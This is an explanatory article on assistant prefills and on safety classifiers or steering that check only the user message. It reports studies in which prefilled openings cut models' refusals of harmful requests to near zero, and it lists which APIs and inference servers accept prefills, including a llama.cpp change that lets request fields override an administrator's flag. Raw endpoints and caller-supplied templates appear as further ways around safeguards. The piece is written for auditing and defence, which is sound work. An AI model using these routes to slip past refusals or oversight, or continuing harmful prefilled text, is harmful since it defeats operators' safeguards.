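# Assistant prefill and LLM safeguards that cover only the user message: what is exposed and how to audit it

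## What is an assistant prefill, and what is a safeguard that covers only the user message?

An assistant prefill is text that someone other than the language model puts at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. For example, a developer who wants JSON, a common text format for structured data, can prefill an opening brace so that the model continues from there instead of starting with a greeting or an explanation.

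A deployed system usually has a safety stack, which consists of the refusals the model learned in training and the classifiers, filters and steering methods the operator added around it. Some of these safeguards check only the user's message. A prefill is part of the assistant's turn, so those safeguards never examine it, which is why this ordinary formatting tool matters for safety.

### From a list of messages to one token sequence

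A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text (words, parts of words, punctuation) that make up its input and output. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and the software converts the list into a single sequence using a rule called the chat template. Control tokens usually mark where each message begins and ends. Templates differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. These two mark the user's text with different tokens, and either would perform far worse with the other's.

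The role labels the speaker. System messages contain the operator's standing instructions, user messages contain the request, assistant messages contain the model's own output, and tool messages contain the results of calls to outside software such as a weather service. The harmony format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models adds a developer role for what most people call the system prompt. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's guide to the format gives priority to system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages.

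These role labels don't always show where text came from. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for the prompts of agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, and it lists observations and tool results under the user role along with other external input. The file *chat template.jinja*, a community copy of one template, wraps tool results inside a user turn, so the user turn in the finished sequence can hold text that a filter selecting messages labelled "user" never received. Some templates also insert text that nobody in the conversation typed. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives the example of a default system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, though the Qwen-3 template leaves it out.

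After the last message, the template normally adds a generation prompt, the tokens that open an empty assistant turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some models don't need these tokens, and where the prompt ends varies. In the harmony format, it ends partway through the assistant message's header, and the model writes the rest of the header, including whether the text that follows is reasoning or the final answer.

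The sequence also has to contain the whole conversation history, because the model keeps no memory of the conversation between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives statelessness as the default (both as of October 2026). The client, the program that calls the API, therefore resends everything each time, including the model's earlier answers. The client can also invent those answers. Anthropic's page says that earlier assistant messages need not come from its Claude models, and its example includes an invented one. Both companies also offer ways to keep the conversation on their servers. OpenAI can store it as a lasting object or chain each response to the previous one. Anthropic has a beta feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request.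 In the stateless case, an assistant message is only the client's account of what the model wrote, and nothing in ordinary text proves who wrote it.

### One request, rendered twice

For example, a user might ask for the name Ada Lovelace as JSON. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a format in which each turn consists of an opening marker, the role name, a line break, the content and a closing marker. The table shows the resulting sequence in words, from top to bottom, first with an empty assistant turn and then with one that already contains a brace.

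| Part of the sequence | Empty assistant turn | Assistant turn with a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Opening marker, "system", "Answer briefly.", closing marker | Identical |
| Request | Opening marker, "user", "Return the name Ada Lovelace as JSON.", closing marker | Identical |
| Generation prompt | Opening marker, "assistant", line break | Identical |
| Start of the answer | **Free generation begins here** | `{` |
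| Next position | Whatever the model writes second | **Free generation begins here** |

The brace in the right-hand column is a prefill because no closing marker follows it. If the template closed the turn, the sequence would contain a finished assistant message one character long, and the model would start another message or do something less predictable. Whether a trailing assistant message (an assistant-role message that comes last in a request) becomes a prefill therefore depends on the software that receives it. As of October 2026, Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline treats such a message as a prefill unless the developer overrides that default, vLLM, an inference server, has a request field for choosing, and Anthropic returns an error for every Claude model after the 4.5 generation.

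Many recent models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and a prefill can go in either part. In the Transformers library, a prefill in the answer field closes the reasoning block before generation starts. A prefill in the reasoning field leaves the block open, and the model continues the reasoning.

A template can also add a prefill by itself. When a developer turns off reasoning for Qwen-3, the template inserts an empty reasoning block right after the generation prompt, which Hugging Face calls "a simple prefill". An operator may therefore be using a prefill on every request without knowing it.

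### What the model computes after a prefill

Let x stand for the whole sequence up to and including the generation prompt, and let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be the tokens of the answer. Normally the model draws each token from

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

a probability distribution over possible next tokens, given the request and the answer so far. With a prefill of k tokens, p₁ to pₖ, the first k draws do not take place. The first free token comes from

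P(yₖ₊₁ | x, p₁, …, pₖ),

and each later token depends on the prefill in the same way. In the example k is 1, assuming that the brace is a single token, and the first free token is probably a quotation mark or a line break.

Prefilling removes from the calculation the probability that the model would have chosen this opening itself, which is the product P(p₁ | x) × P(p₂ | x, p₁) × … × P(pₖ | x, p₁, …, pₖ₋₁). If a model would begin 20% of its answers with a brace when given no prefill, prefilling the brace gives the same distribution of continuations as sampling many answers and keeping only those that begin with one, apart from small effects of how text splits into tokens at the join. The same holds if the model would have chosen the opening once in a million answers. It still continues from the supplied text, and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens were supplied and which were generated.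 If the model would have put a refusal in those first k positions, it no longer can, although it may still refuse later.

This is also why an instruction is weaker than a prefill. Asking the model in the system prompt to begin with a brace makes a brace more likely, whereas a prefill starts the response with one.

### Why developers write the opening themselves

In model makers' own guidance, the most common reason to use a prefill is to control the output format. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older page with sample code for a 2024 model, recommends prefilling the opening brace so that the model skips its preamble and a program can parse the result without cleaning it. Prefills can also control the format of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one of Anthropic's current examples, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, the user asks for the Latin for "ant"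 and the prefill is "The answer is (". The developer limits the output to one token, and the model returns C.

Another reason to prefill is to control style. For role-play, the older page suggests prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep the model in character through a long conversation.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains how developers can manage without prefills on newer models and lists what people had used them for. These uses include formatting output, resuming an answer that broke off, getting around unnecessary refusals, and refreshing or injecting context in long conversations. To resume an answer, the developer sends the unfinished text back as the start of the assistant turn, and the model continues from there. To inject context, the developer puts reminders or background material in the assistant turn, and someone else may have written that material.

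### What a safeguard reads, where it acts and when it runs

Whether a safeguard covers a prefill depends on three properties, which can vary independently. Operators often describe a safeguard by its type, such as "a classifier" or "steering", but the type alone is not enough to tell.

Safeguards can differ in the text they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers for production use, compares two systems. The older one pairs an input classifier, which labels the prompt before the model answers, with an output classifier, which reads only the answer as it streams out. The newer one uses an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone and then keeps evaluating the answer in the context of that prompt. The researchers found that their standard input classifiers already worked well as exchange classifiers, so they gave them no special training. The same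 trained classifier can therefore cover the user's side alone or both sides, depending on the text that the surrounding software passes to it.

An output classifier can also miss the prefill, because Anthropic's API returns only the continuation. In the multiple-choice example, a classifier that checked only the returned text would receive a single letter. To give it the full answer, an operator has to join the prefill and the continuation first.

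A safeguard can act at different positions from the ones it reads. This is clearest in activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations at run time. An operator can add the vector while the model processes the user's tokens, while it generates the answer, or throughout. The gate, which is the test that decides whether to switch steering on for a given request, may read the user's text even when the steering acts on the answer. Calling such a system "steering on the user message" omits where the steering takes effect.

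A prefill comes after the prompt, and in a typical language model the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) points out that everything the model computes over the prompt is therefore the same with or without a prefill. A gate or a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activations) that reads only the prompt will return the same result in both cases, so it cannot detect the prefill, though the prefill cannot hide the request from it either.

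Finally, a safeguard can run before, during or after generation, and this timing limits what text it can check. A check that runs before generation can't examine the model's continuation, which doesn't exist yet. It can examine the prefill if the operator provides it, since the prefill either came with the request or was added by the software on the way to the model.

A user-message safeguard is a classifier or steering method that reads or acts on only the user's text. It usually runs before generation, but a classifier that reads only the user's message after the answer is complete also counts. A check on the complete rendered sequence, including the prefill, does not count, even if it runs before the answer begins. In the notation above, a classifier of this kind returns a verdict g(u), which depends only on the user's text u. Two requests with the same u and different prefills therefore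 receive the same verdict, even though the model draws its answers from two different distributions.

### Who can write in the assistant turn

Whether this gap matters in a given system depends on who can reach the start of the answer. There are four candidates.

The operator, who runs the system, can write the prefill through application code or the template. A fixed brace that the server adds to every request is the operator's text, and so is the empty reasoning block in Qwen-3's template once the operator adopts that template.

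A direct API customer sends the list of messages and sets each one's role. The customer can therefore write the opening of any answer, unless the server rejects or closes a trailing assistant message. The same company can be a customer to the model provider and the operator to its own users, and the provider and those users may disagree about whether its prefills are trustworthy.

An application's end user normally controls one text box, whose contents become a user message. Because the model's API is stateless, the application sends the whole conversation with each request. If it assembles that conversation in the user's browser and its server forwards the messages unchanged, the user can alter the assistant messages or add one at the end. A button for continuing a cut-off answer gives the user similar access if they can edit the partial answer before the application sends it back.

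The fourth candidate is a third party who has no account with anyone involved. An application may retrieve a web page, email or shared document and insert an extract into the assistant turn as context. If the extract comes last and the server leaves the turn open, the third party has written the beginning of the answer. For newer Claude models, which reject prefills, Anthropic advises developers to put injected reminders in the user turn or supply context through tools.

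Text that a safeguard doesn't check is an exposure only if someone the operator doesn't trust can write it. Suppose the request for a name as JSON goes through an application whose only added safeguard is a classifier on the user message. If the server discards any assistant text from the browser and appends a fixed brace, the classifier never reads the brace, but this is not an exposure because no outsider can change it. If the server instead forwards whatever list of messages the browser sends, the user can choose how the answer begins, and the classifier still reads only the user message.

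## How much does a prefilled opening weaken a model's own refusals?

When an outsider can choose how an answer begins and no added safeguard checks that opening, the only protection left is the model's own training to refuse. On small open-weight models, a prefill of a few words can cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 100% to almost zero. The effect varies a lot among larger and newer models, and at least one hosted model's refusal rate hardly changes.

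### Why the first few tokens matter

The usual explanation is what *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls shallow safety alignment. The paper argues that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. That is enough to start a refusal, which the model then continues as it would any other text.

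Refusals tend to start the same way. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Prefilling refusals like these made base models, which have had no safety training, look nearly as safe as trained ones. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on which of five refusal openings was used. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

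This shows that training could take the shortcut of changing only the opening. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the trained model with its base model at each position k:

D(k) = KL( P_trained(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

The notation is the same as before, except that the y's are now the tokens of a harmful answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two models predict the next token identically. For both Llama and Gemma, D(k) was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After those first few tokens, the trained model predicts the next token of a harmful answer much as the base model would.

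The paper attributes this to the way companies train models. People who write example answers have little reason to write one that starts out harmful and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

A simplified calculation shows how much a prefill can change a test result. Let a be the probability that the model opens without refusing, and b the probability that it goes on to answer harmfully after such an opening. An ordinary test measures a × b, while a test with a prefill measures something close to b. With invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.95 for b, the model would answer fewer than 1% of harmful requests in the ordinary test and about 95% with the prefill. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful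 continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

How shallow a model's refusals are depends on how it was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers with one that presents the training material in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the staged method suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged across three models. It also made the models more resistant to prefills, which the paper attributes to the deeper suppression.

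### How far refusals fell in small open models

Kwon, an independent researcher, measured in July 2026 how much a prefilled opening reduces refusals. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and the prefill was a short phrase agreeing to help. A script counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The four main models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Kwon added two more to see whether the effect persisted in larger models.

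| Model | Refusal rate without a prefill | Refusal rate with the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In the Qwen and Phi families, the largest model kept the most refusals. With so few models and one main opening, this is weak evidence that size helps. The wording of the opening also matters. Across six agreeing openings, the refusal rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and with most of them it was 7% or less.

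Counting refusals with a phrase list can overstate compliance, because an answer with no refusal phrase may still contain nothing harmful. Kwon checked the content of 50 answers per model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 of the 50 contained no refusal. An automatic rule found harmful instructions in 36 of those 48, and reading the rest by hand raised the total to 45. In the other three small models, between 69% and 95% of the non-refusals were substantively harmful, so the drop in refusals shown in the table mostly reflects real compliance.

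When the prefill announced a poem, the model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the agreeing prefill. A low refusal rate after a prefill therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is giving harmful answers. Operators also can't use these figures to estimate how much a fixed JSON brace weakens refusals, because the openings tested were phrases, not formatting marks.

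### Where in the answer the refusal fails

Kwon also tried to find the part of the answer where the prefill has its effect. A probe trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a "harm direction" that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. With the prefill in place, Kwon added this direction back to the activations at different positions in a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens, and checked where it brought refusals back.

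Adding the direction over the first half of the window raised refusal from 3% to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Refusal reached only 6% when the direction was added over the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added only at the onset of the answer. The failure therefore spans more than one token but ends early in the answer. The first half includes the prefill, and the increase depended on adding the direction there. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model had generated, refusal stayed at 3% or below.

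Part of the recovery came from simply disturbing the model. In a related run, random directions restored refusal to 14% on average, compared with 48% for the harm direction of the same size. For a second method, Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused without a prefill and when it complied after one, and added this difference over the early part of the answer. This raised refusal to 74% on requests not used to calculate the difference, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals. The result for Phi-3-mini was similar, at 69%.

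These results show where the failure occurs but not why. The prefill might suppress something that safety training added, or the model might simply be continuing the text in front of it. To test this, Kwon blocked the early answer tokens from drawing on the prefill through attention, the mechanism by which a token uses information from earlier ones. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead gave a refusal rate of 1%.

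Kwon then repeated this on the base version of the same model, which has no safety training for a prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the block cut harmful content from 68% to 30%. Since the dependence on the prefill exists without safety training, most of it is probably ordinary text continuation. Safety training still had a small effect. Of the probability that the block removed from compliant text, 24% went to refusal words in the trained model, compared with 3% in the base model.

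This fits the account by Qi and colleagues, with the critical region extended from the first few tokens to the prefill and a short stretch after it. However, the study is one person's work on mostly small models, and the full set of interventions covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. All the refusal rates depend on the phrase list, although the results of the separate content check moved in the opposite direction throughout, as expected. Blocking attention restored less than half of the lost refusals, so the blocked attention accounts for only part of the mechanism. On the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model, blocking it reduced harmful content but did not restore refusals.

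### Longer prefills

Kwon's main test used a fixed prefill, a short standard opening. A deep prefill is much longer and can run to hundreds of tokens or more. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence in *Any-Depth Alignment* and measured how undefended models respond to short and long openings. They prepared long harmful answers, put the first part of each at the start of the assistant's turn, and searched the model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

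A 25-token prefill cut refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across four benchmarks. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method, on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, still refused 47% to 61% of the time at that length. Training can therefore make a model fail later in the answer, but it didn't prevent failure in this test.

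Kwon found that, among short prefills, adding the harm direction early in the answer restored refusal in 86% of cases when the prefill was very short, but in at most 12% when it was longer and committed the model more firmly to helping.

These deep-prefill figures measure whether the model stops, not how much help it gives. Someone who supplies 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has those tokens, and a test for refusal phrases doesn't show whether the continuation adds anything useful. The test also misses refusals that come after the 50-token limit. For an operator, deep prefills matter most where long passages of assistant text come from outside, for example when an application resumes a partial answer that a user can edit.

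### How much models differ

A prefilled opening weakens refusals in many models, but not equally. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 study by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, as evidence that the weakness is widespread. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested three hosted models. One gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time under any condition, while another gave them close to 100% of the time under the worst condition.

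The resistant model was Claude Haiku 4.5. Brůna and colleagues point out that Anthropic lists prefill susceptibility among its evaluation criteria, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the model to resist prefills. The result does show that a model can accept prefills and still refuse. It is only weak evidence about later Claude models, which outside researchers can't test this way because Anthropic's API rejects prefills for those models.

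An operator therefore can't apply one model's figure to another. The published figures also measure different things. Kwon and Zhang et al. count refusal phrases, whereas Qi et al. and Brůna et al. had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. Because the studies used different openings too, their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

### Can a model notice that someone else wrote its opening?

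One possible reason for these differences is prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or edited. Brůna and colleagues suggest that it may explain the resistance they saw. Wang and colleagues tested the ability directly and distinguished detection from resistance. A model detects inserted text if it correctly reports it when asked. It resists if its answer moves away from the inserted text and back towards what it would normally write, whether or not it reports anything.

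The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for or against that answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. They avoided harmful requests because a model that refuses to continue harmful text may be reacting to the harm without noticing that the text was inserted.

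Of the eight models with enough stable preferences to test, four detected insertions better than chance: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never reported one. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on text it had written itself, so its positive reports were informative, but it detected only 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its preference, depending on where they were.

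Detection also didn't reliably change what the model wrote. In 28% of cases with a prefilled answer opening, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the insertion but later identified it. In another 12%, it moved away from the inserted position without identifying the insertion. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

Detecting a prefill and resisting it seem to depend on different cues. The three Claude models became much better at detecting inserted text when another model had reworded it, but rewording had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore appear to resist a prefill because it is returning to its normal answer, without any sign that it knows the text was inserted. This makes awareness of the prefill a doubtful explanation for Claude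 Haiku 4.5's refusals, though the questions here were harmless and refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

How the researchers asked also made a large difference. When inserted reasoning argued against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, letting the model think before answering the detection question raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention a prefill attack. A warning in the system prompt raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but when the conversation included an earlier turn, the model also backed away from its own genuine text more often, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

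In longer, more realistic transcripts, some of the apparent awareness came from artifacts of the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the earlier assistant turns described seriously misaligned actions, but Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by the model itself, so they couldn't measure false alarms. In another test, their evaluation software had left hidden tags in some assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

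In another test, closer to ordinary use, the researchers replaced an assistant turn in an existing conversation and simply asked the model to continue. Models almost never mentioned the replacement. Of the 14 models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so without being asked directly.

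## Which APIs and inference servers accept a prefilled answer?

A prefill can weaken a model's refusals only if the software in front of the model accepts it. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject prefills. Some other hosted services accept them, as do several widely used inference servers, the programs operators install to run models themselves.

Suppose a request ends with an assistant message containing only an opening brace. The software can leave that turn open, so the model continues after the brace. It can close the turn and open a new one, so the model treats the brace as a finished message and writes another. It can also drop the message without telling the caller or reject the whole request with an error.

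The caller can choose how the answer begins only if the assistant turn is left open. If the turn is closed, the model starts a new message, which can begin with a refusal.

An error is easy to recognise, but the other three outcomes all produce a normal-looking answer. The operator can usually tell which one occurred from how the model responds to the brace. A model that continues from it tends to write a quotation mark next, while a model that starts a new message tends to write its own brace or a greeting. Some services return the supplied text together with the continuation, so the operator has to allow for that when reading the result.

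### Hosted APIs

The table covers the main hosted services. DeepSeek and Mistral develop their own models, Groq mainly hosts open-weight models from other developers, and Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers. The rows dated 2025 describe that year's versions. Providers can change their prefill support at any time, so an operator should confirm those rows with a test request before relying on them.

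| API | How a caller asks for a prefill | What happens to a trailing assistant message | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Not available | Rejected with an error | December 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Puts the assistant message last, with thinking off | Continued | December 2026 |
| OpenAI, chat API | Not available | Closed, and the model writes a new message | 2025 |
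| Google, Gemini API | No dedicated field | Depends on the model, so it needs a test | 2025 |
| DeepSeek, beta address | Sets `prefix` to true on the last message | Continued | 2025 |
| Mistral | Sets `prefix` to true on the last message | Continued with the field, rejected without it | 2025 |
| Groq | Puts the assistant message last | Continued | 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | Rejected by Claude 4.6 and later, continued by the Claude 4.5 generation, varies for other makers' models | 2026 |

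Unlike the others, DeepSeek's beta feature lets the caller write the model's reasoning, in a field called `reasoning_content`, as well as the start of the visible answer. A safeguard that joins the prefill to the continuation but leaves out this field would miss part of the model's input.

Mistral continues a prefilled answer only if a true-or-false field is set to true, and otherwise rejects it. An application that builds the message list itself and never sets the field is safe from an accidental prefill, but one that forwards message objects from a browser unchanged may also forward the field.

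Whether Bedrock accepts a prefill depends on the model, since the service hosts models from companies with different rules. Reports disagree, and for Claude at least, much of the disagreement comes from differences between model versions. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock could use a prefill, but the same code fails with Sonnet 4.6. Amazon's guidance for its first Nova models suggested prefilling the start of a JSON answer.

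### How Anthropic removed prefills from Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation still recommended prefilling, though not with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Support ended with the Claude 4.6 generation. If a request to one of those models, any later model or Claude Mythos Preview ends with a prefilled assistant message, the API returns HTTP status 400 (invalid request). According to Anthropic's list of API errors (as of August 2026), the error message includes "The conversation must end with a user message."

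That page lists replacements for prefills but gives no reason for removing them. The restriction stops outside callers from prefilling answers, but it isn't evidence of how a newer Claude model would behave if it had to continue an opening written by someone else.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* (as of November 2026), Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill when thinking is off, but Haiku 5.5 returns the error whether thinking is on or off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the error as unchanged from the previous version for these newest models, which were released on 9 November 2026.

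Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that on 3 December 2026, only two models from before the 4.6 generation remained on the platforms that Anthropic runs itself: the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and one of two Google Cloud offerings. Claude Opus 4.5 was due to retire on 22 January 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still fully supported and should stay available until at least the start of February 2027, because Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. Sonnet 4.5 had retired on 30 November 2026.

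Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed offering on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that accepts prefills can remain available there after Anthropic has withdrawn it elsewhere. To tell whether a prefill is possible, an operator needs to know both the exact model and the platform. On Anthropic's own API, the console's usage export breaks calls down by API key and model, which helps operators find applications that still use an old model.

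The recommended replacements for prefill also change what a user-message safeguard can check. To continue an interrupted answer on Haiku 5.5, the developer quotes the unfinished text in a new user message and asks the model to continue it. A classifier on the user message then receives that text, provided it runs on the full message sent to the model and not only on what the user typed. The model also generates the first token of its reply, which the developer would supply with a prefill.

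### Routers, cloud platforms and compatibility endpoints

Many applications don't call a model's maker directly, and each layer in between can change what happens to a trailing assistant message.

Sometimes an intermediary service passes along the model developer's decision on prefill. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a complaint on Google's developer forum, includes an error log from 20 June 2026. The log shows that a prefill sent to Claude through a Google service was rejected with the same wording that Anthropic uses.

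Other layers alter the request so that it succeeds. Since April 2026, Agno, a framework for building agents, has added a user message when a conversation with Claude ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefills (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, Agno, 2026). The assistant text then becomes a finished earlier turn. A developer testing through Agno therefore sees a normal answer to messages that would return an error if sent directly to Anthropic.

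A router forwards each request to one of several providers that serve the chosen model, which makes it harder to predict whether a prefill will work. OpenRouter, one of the larger routers, documented in 2025 that users can prefill an answer by ending the request with an ordinary assistant message. But whether the model continues that message depends on the provider, which can change from one request to the next.

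Some providers offer a compatibility endpoint, an API address that accepts requests in another provider's format. It may accept a prefill that the provider's native endpoint rejects, because separate code translates the request and may not apply the same checks. Testing one endpoint therefore doesn't show whether the other accepts a prefill, even when both lead to the same model.

### Self-hosted servers

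With open-weight models, what happens to a trailing assistant message depends on the operator's server. vLLM and SGLang are inference servers for heavy workloads, llama.cpp and Ollama are popular for running models on ordinary computers, and Text Generation Inference is Hugging Face's server.

| Server | How a caller asks for a prefill | Default for a trailing assistant message | Can an administrator turn prefilling off? | As of |
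|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Sets `continue_final_message` to true and `add_generation_prompt` to false | Closed, and a new turn opened | No dedicated option | 2026 for the fields, 2025 for the rest |
| SGLang | Sets `continue_final_message` to true | Closed, and a new turn opened | No dedicated option | 2025 |
| llama.cpp | Puts the assistant message last, or sets the same two fields as for vLLM | Continued | Yes, but the two fields override the option | May 2026 |
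| Ollama | Puts the assistant message last | Continued if the model's template leaves the turn open | Only by changing the template | 2025 |
| Text Generation Inference | Puts the assistant message last | Continued | No dedicated option | 2025 |

The two fields in the vLLM row control steps in building the token sequence. `add_generation_prompt` adds the generation prompt, which opens a new turn. `continue_final_message` leaves out the closing marker of the last message. vLLM rejects a request that sets both to true, because a server can't both continue the old turn and open a new one.

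Closing the assistant's turn by default protects an operator only from accidental continuation, because anyone who can add fields to the request can ask the server to continue the turn. Outsiders can add those fields if they can reach the server directly from the internet or through a proxy that forwards requests unchanged.

Ollama may continue a prefilled answer with one model but not with another on the same machine, so testing one model doesn't cover the others. Each model comes with its own template, and many templates omit the closing marker when the last message is from the assistant, which lets the model continue that message.

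### llama.cpp's option for turning prefills off

The llama.cpp server shows how a setting can stop doing what an administrator expects. In 2025, the developers made the server automatically continue the last message if it had the assistant role, without the caller having to set anything. They then added a startup flag, `--no-prefill-assistant`, for administrators who wanted the server to treat such a message as finished.

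In May 2026, the project accepted a change by ServeurpersoCom (2026), in *server, webui*, to make its API match vLLM's. Reviewers approved it on 13 May. The server now recognises `continue_final_message`, and when a request sets this field to true and `add_generation_prompt` to false, prefilling starts "regardless of the server side" option, in the words of *server, webui*. As a result, an administrator's startup flag no longer settles the matter:

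| Server's startup setting | What the request contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling on (the default) | Trailing assistant message, neither field | The model continues the message |
| Prefilling off | Trailing assistant message, neither field | The server closes the message and opens a new turn |
| Prefilling off | Trailing assistant message, continuation on and generation prompt off | The model continues the message |
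| Either | Both fields set to true | The server rejects the request with status 400 |

Nothing in the change suggests that its author meant to weaken a safeguard. Its description calls it "Pure API alignment", and the change leaves the prefill logic alone. The fields also support the Continue button on the server's own web page, which now sends them when a user presses it. But an administrator may have set the flag for safety reasons, while the developers treated it as a default that a caller may override.

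The tests that came with the change wouldn't have revealed the conflict. One checks that the new field produces the same token sequence as the older automatic behaviour, and the other that the server rejects contradictory fields. Neither description mentions a server with prefilling turned off.

This is the behaviour as of May 2026, but llama.cpp publishes new builds very often, and a later one may treat the flag differently. An administrator who relies on the flag should test the build in use by sending a harmless request prefilled with an opening brace, with both fields set, to see whether the model continues from the brace. If it does, the administrator also needs something in front of the server that strips the fields or refuses requests that end with an assistant message.

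### Ways to write the whole sequence

Blocking prefills on the chat endpoint doesn't prevent them if the same server also has a raw completion endpoint. This older API takes one string and continues it without applying a chat template, so the caller can write the system instructions, the user's request, the control tokens between them and as much of the answer as they like. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp provide such an endpoint, and Ollama has a raw mode that works the same way.

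A request of this kind has no separate user message, so a safeguard that looks for messages with the user role may skip it entirely, depending on the safeguard's implementation. A safeguard that reads the complete sequence isn't affected. For most operators, it is easier to block outside access to the raw endpoint, since applications built on chat messages don't need it.

A chat template supplied by the caller has much the same effect as a prefilled answer. Some servers let a request replace the model's template with its own. The caller can then add text anywhere in the sequence, including the beginning of the answer. The message list might contain only a harmless question, so a filter that inspects only the messages would miss the added text.

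In 2025, vLLM's developers changed the server to reject a template sent with a request unless the administrator starts it with the option `--trust-request-chat-template`, which is off by default. Earlier versions accepted such templates without any option. Callers may still be able to set the variables that a template reads. For example, the switch that turns off reasoning for Qwen-3 makes the template insert the empty reasoning block that acts as a small prefill. The caller can choose whether that block appears but can't write its contents.

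### Anthropic's check on returned reasoning

An API that rejects prefills still accepts the earlier turns of the conversation from the client, which resends them with each request. With Claude, these turns include the model's reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted thinking blocks and the client sends back so that the model can use it. In September 2026, Anthropic began checking whether the conversation before a returned block has changed since Claude produced the block.

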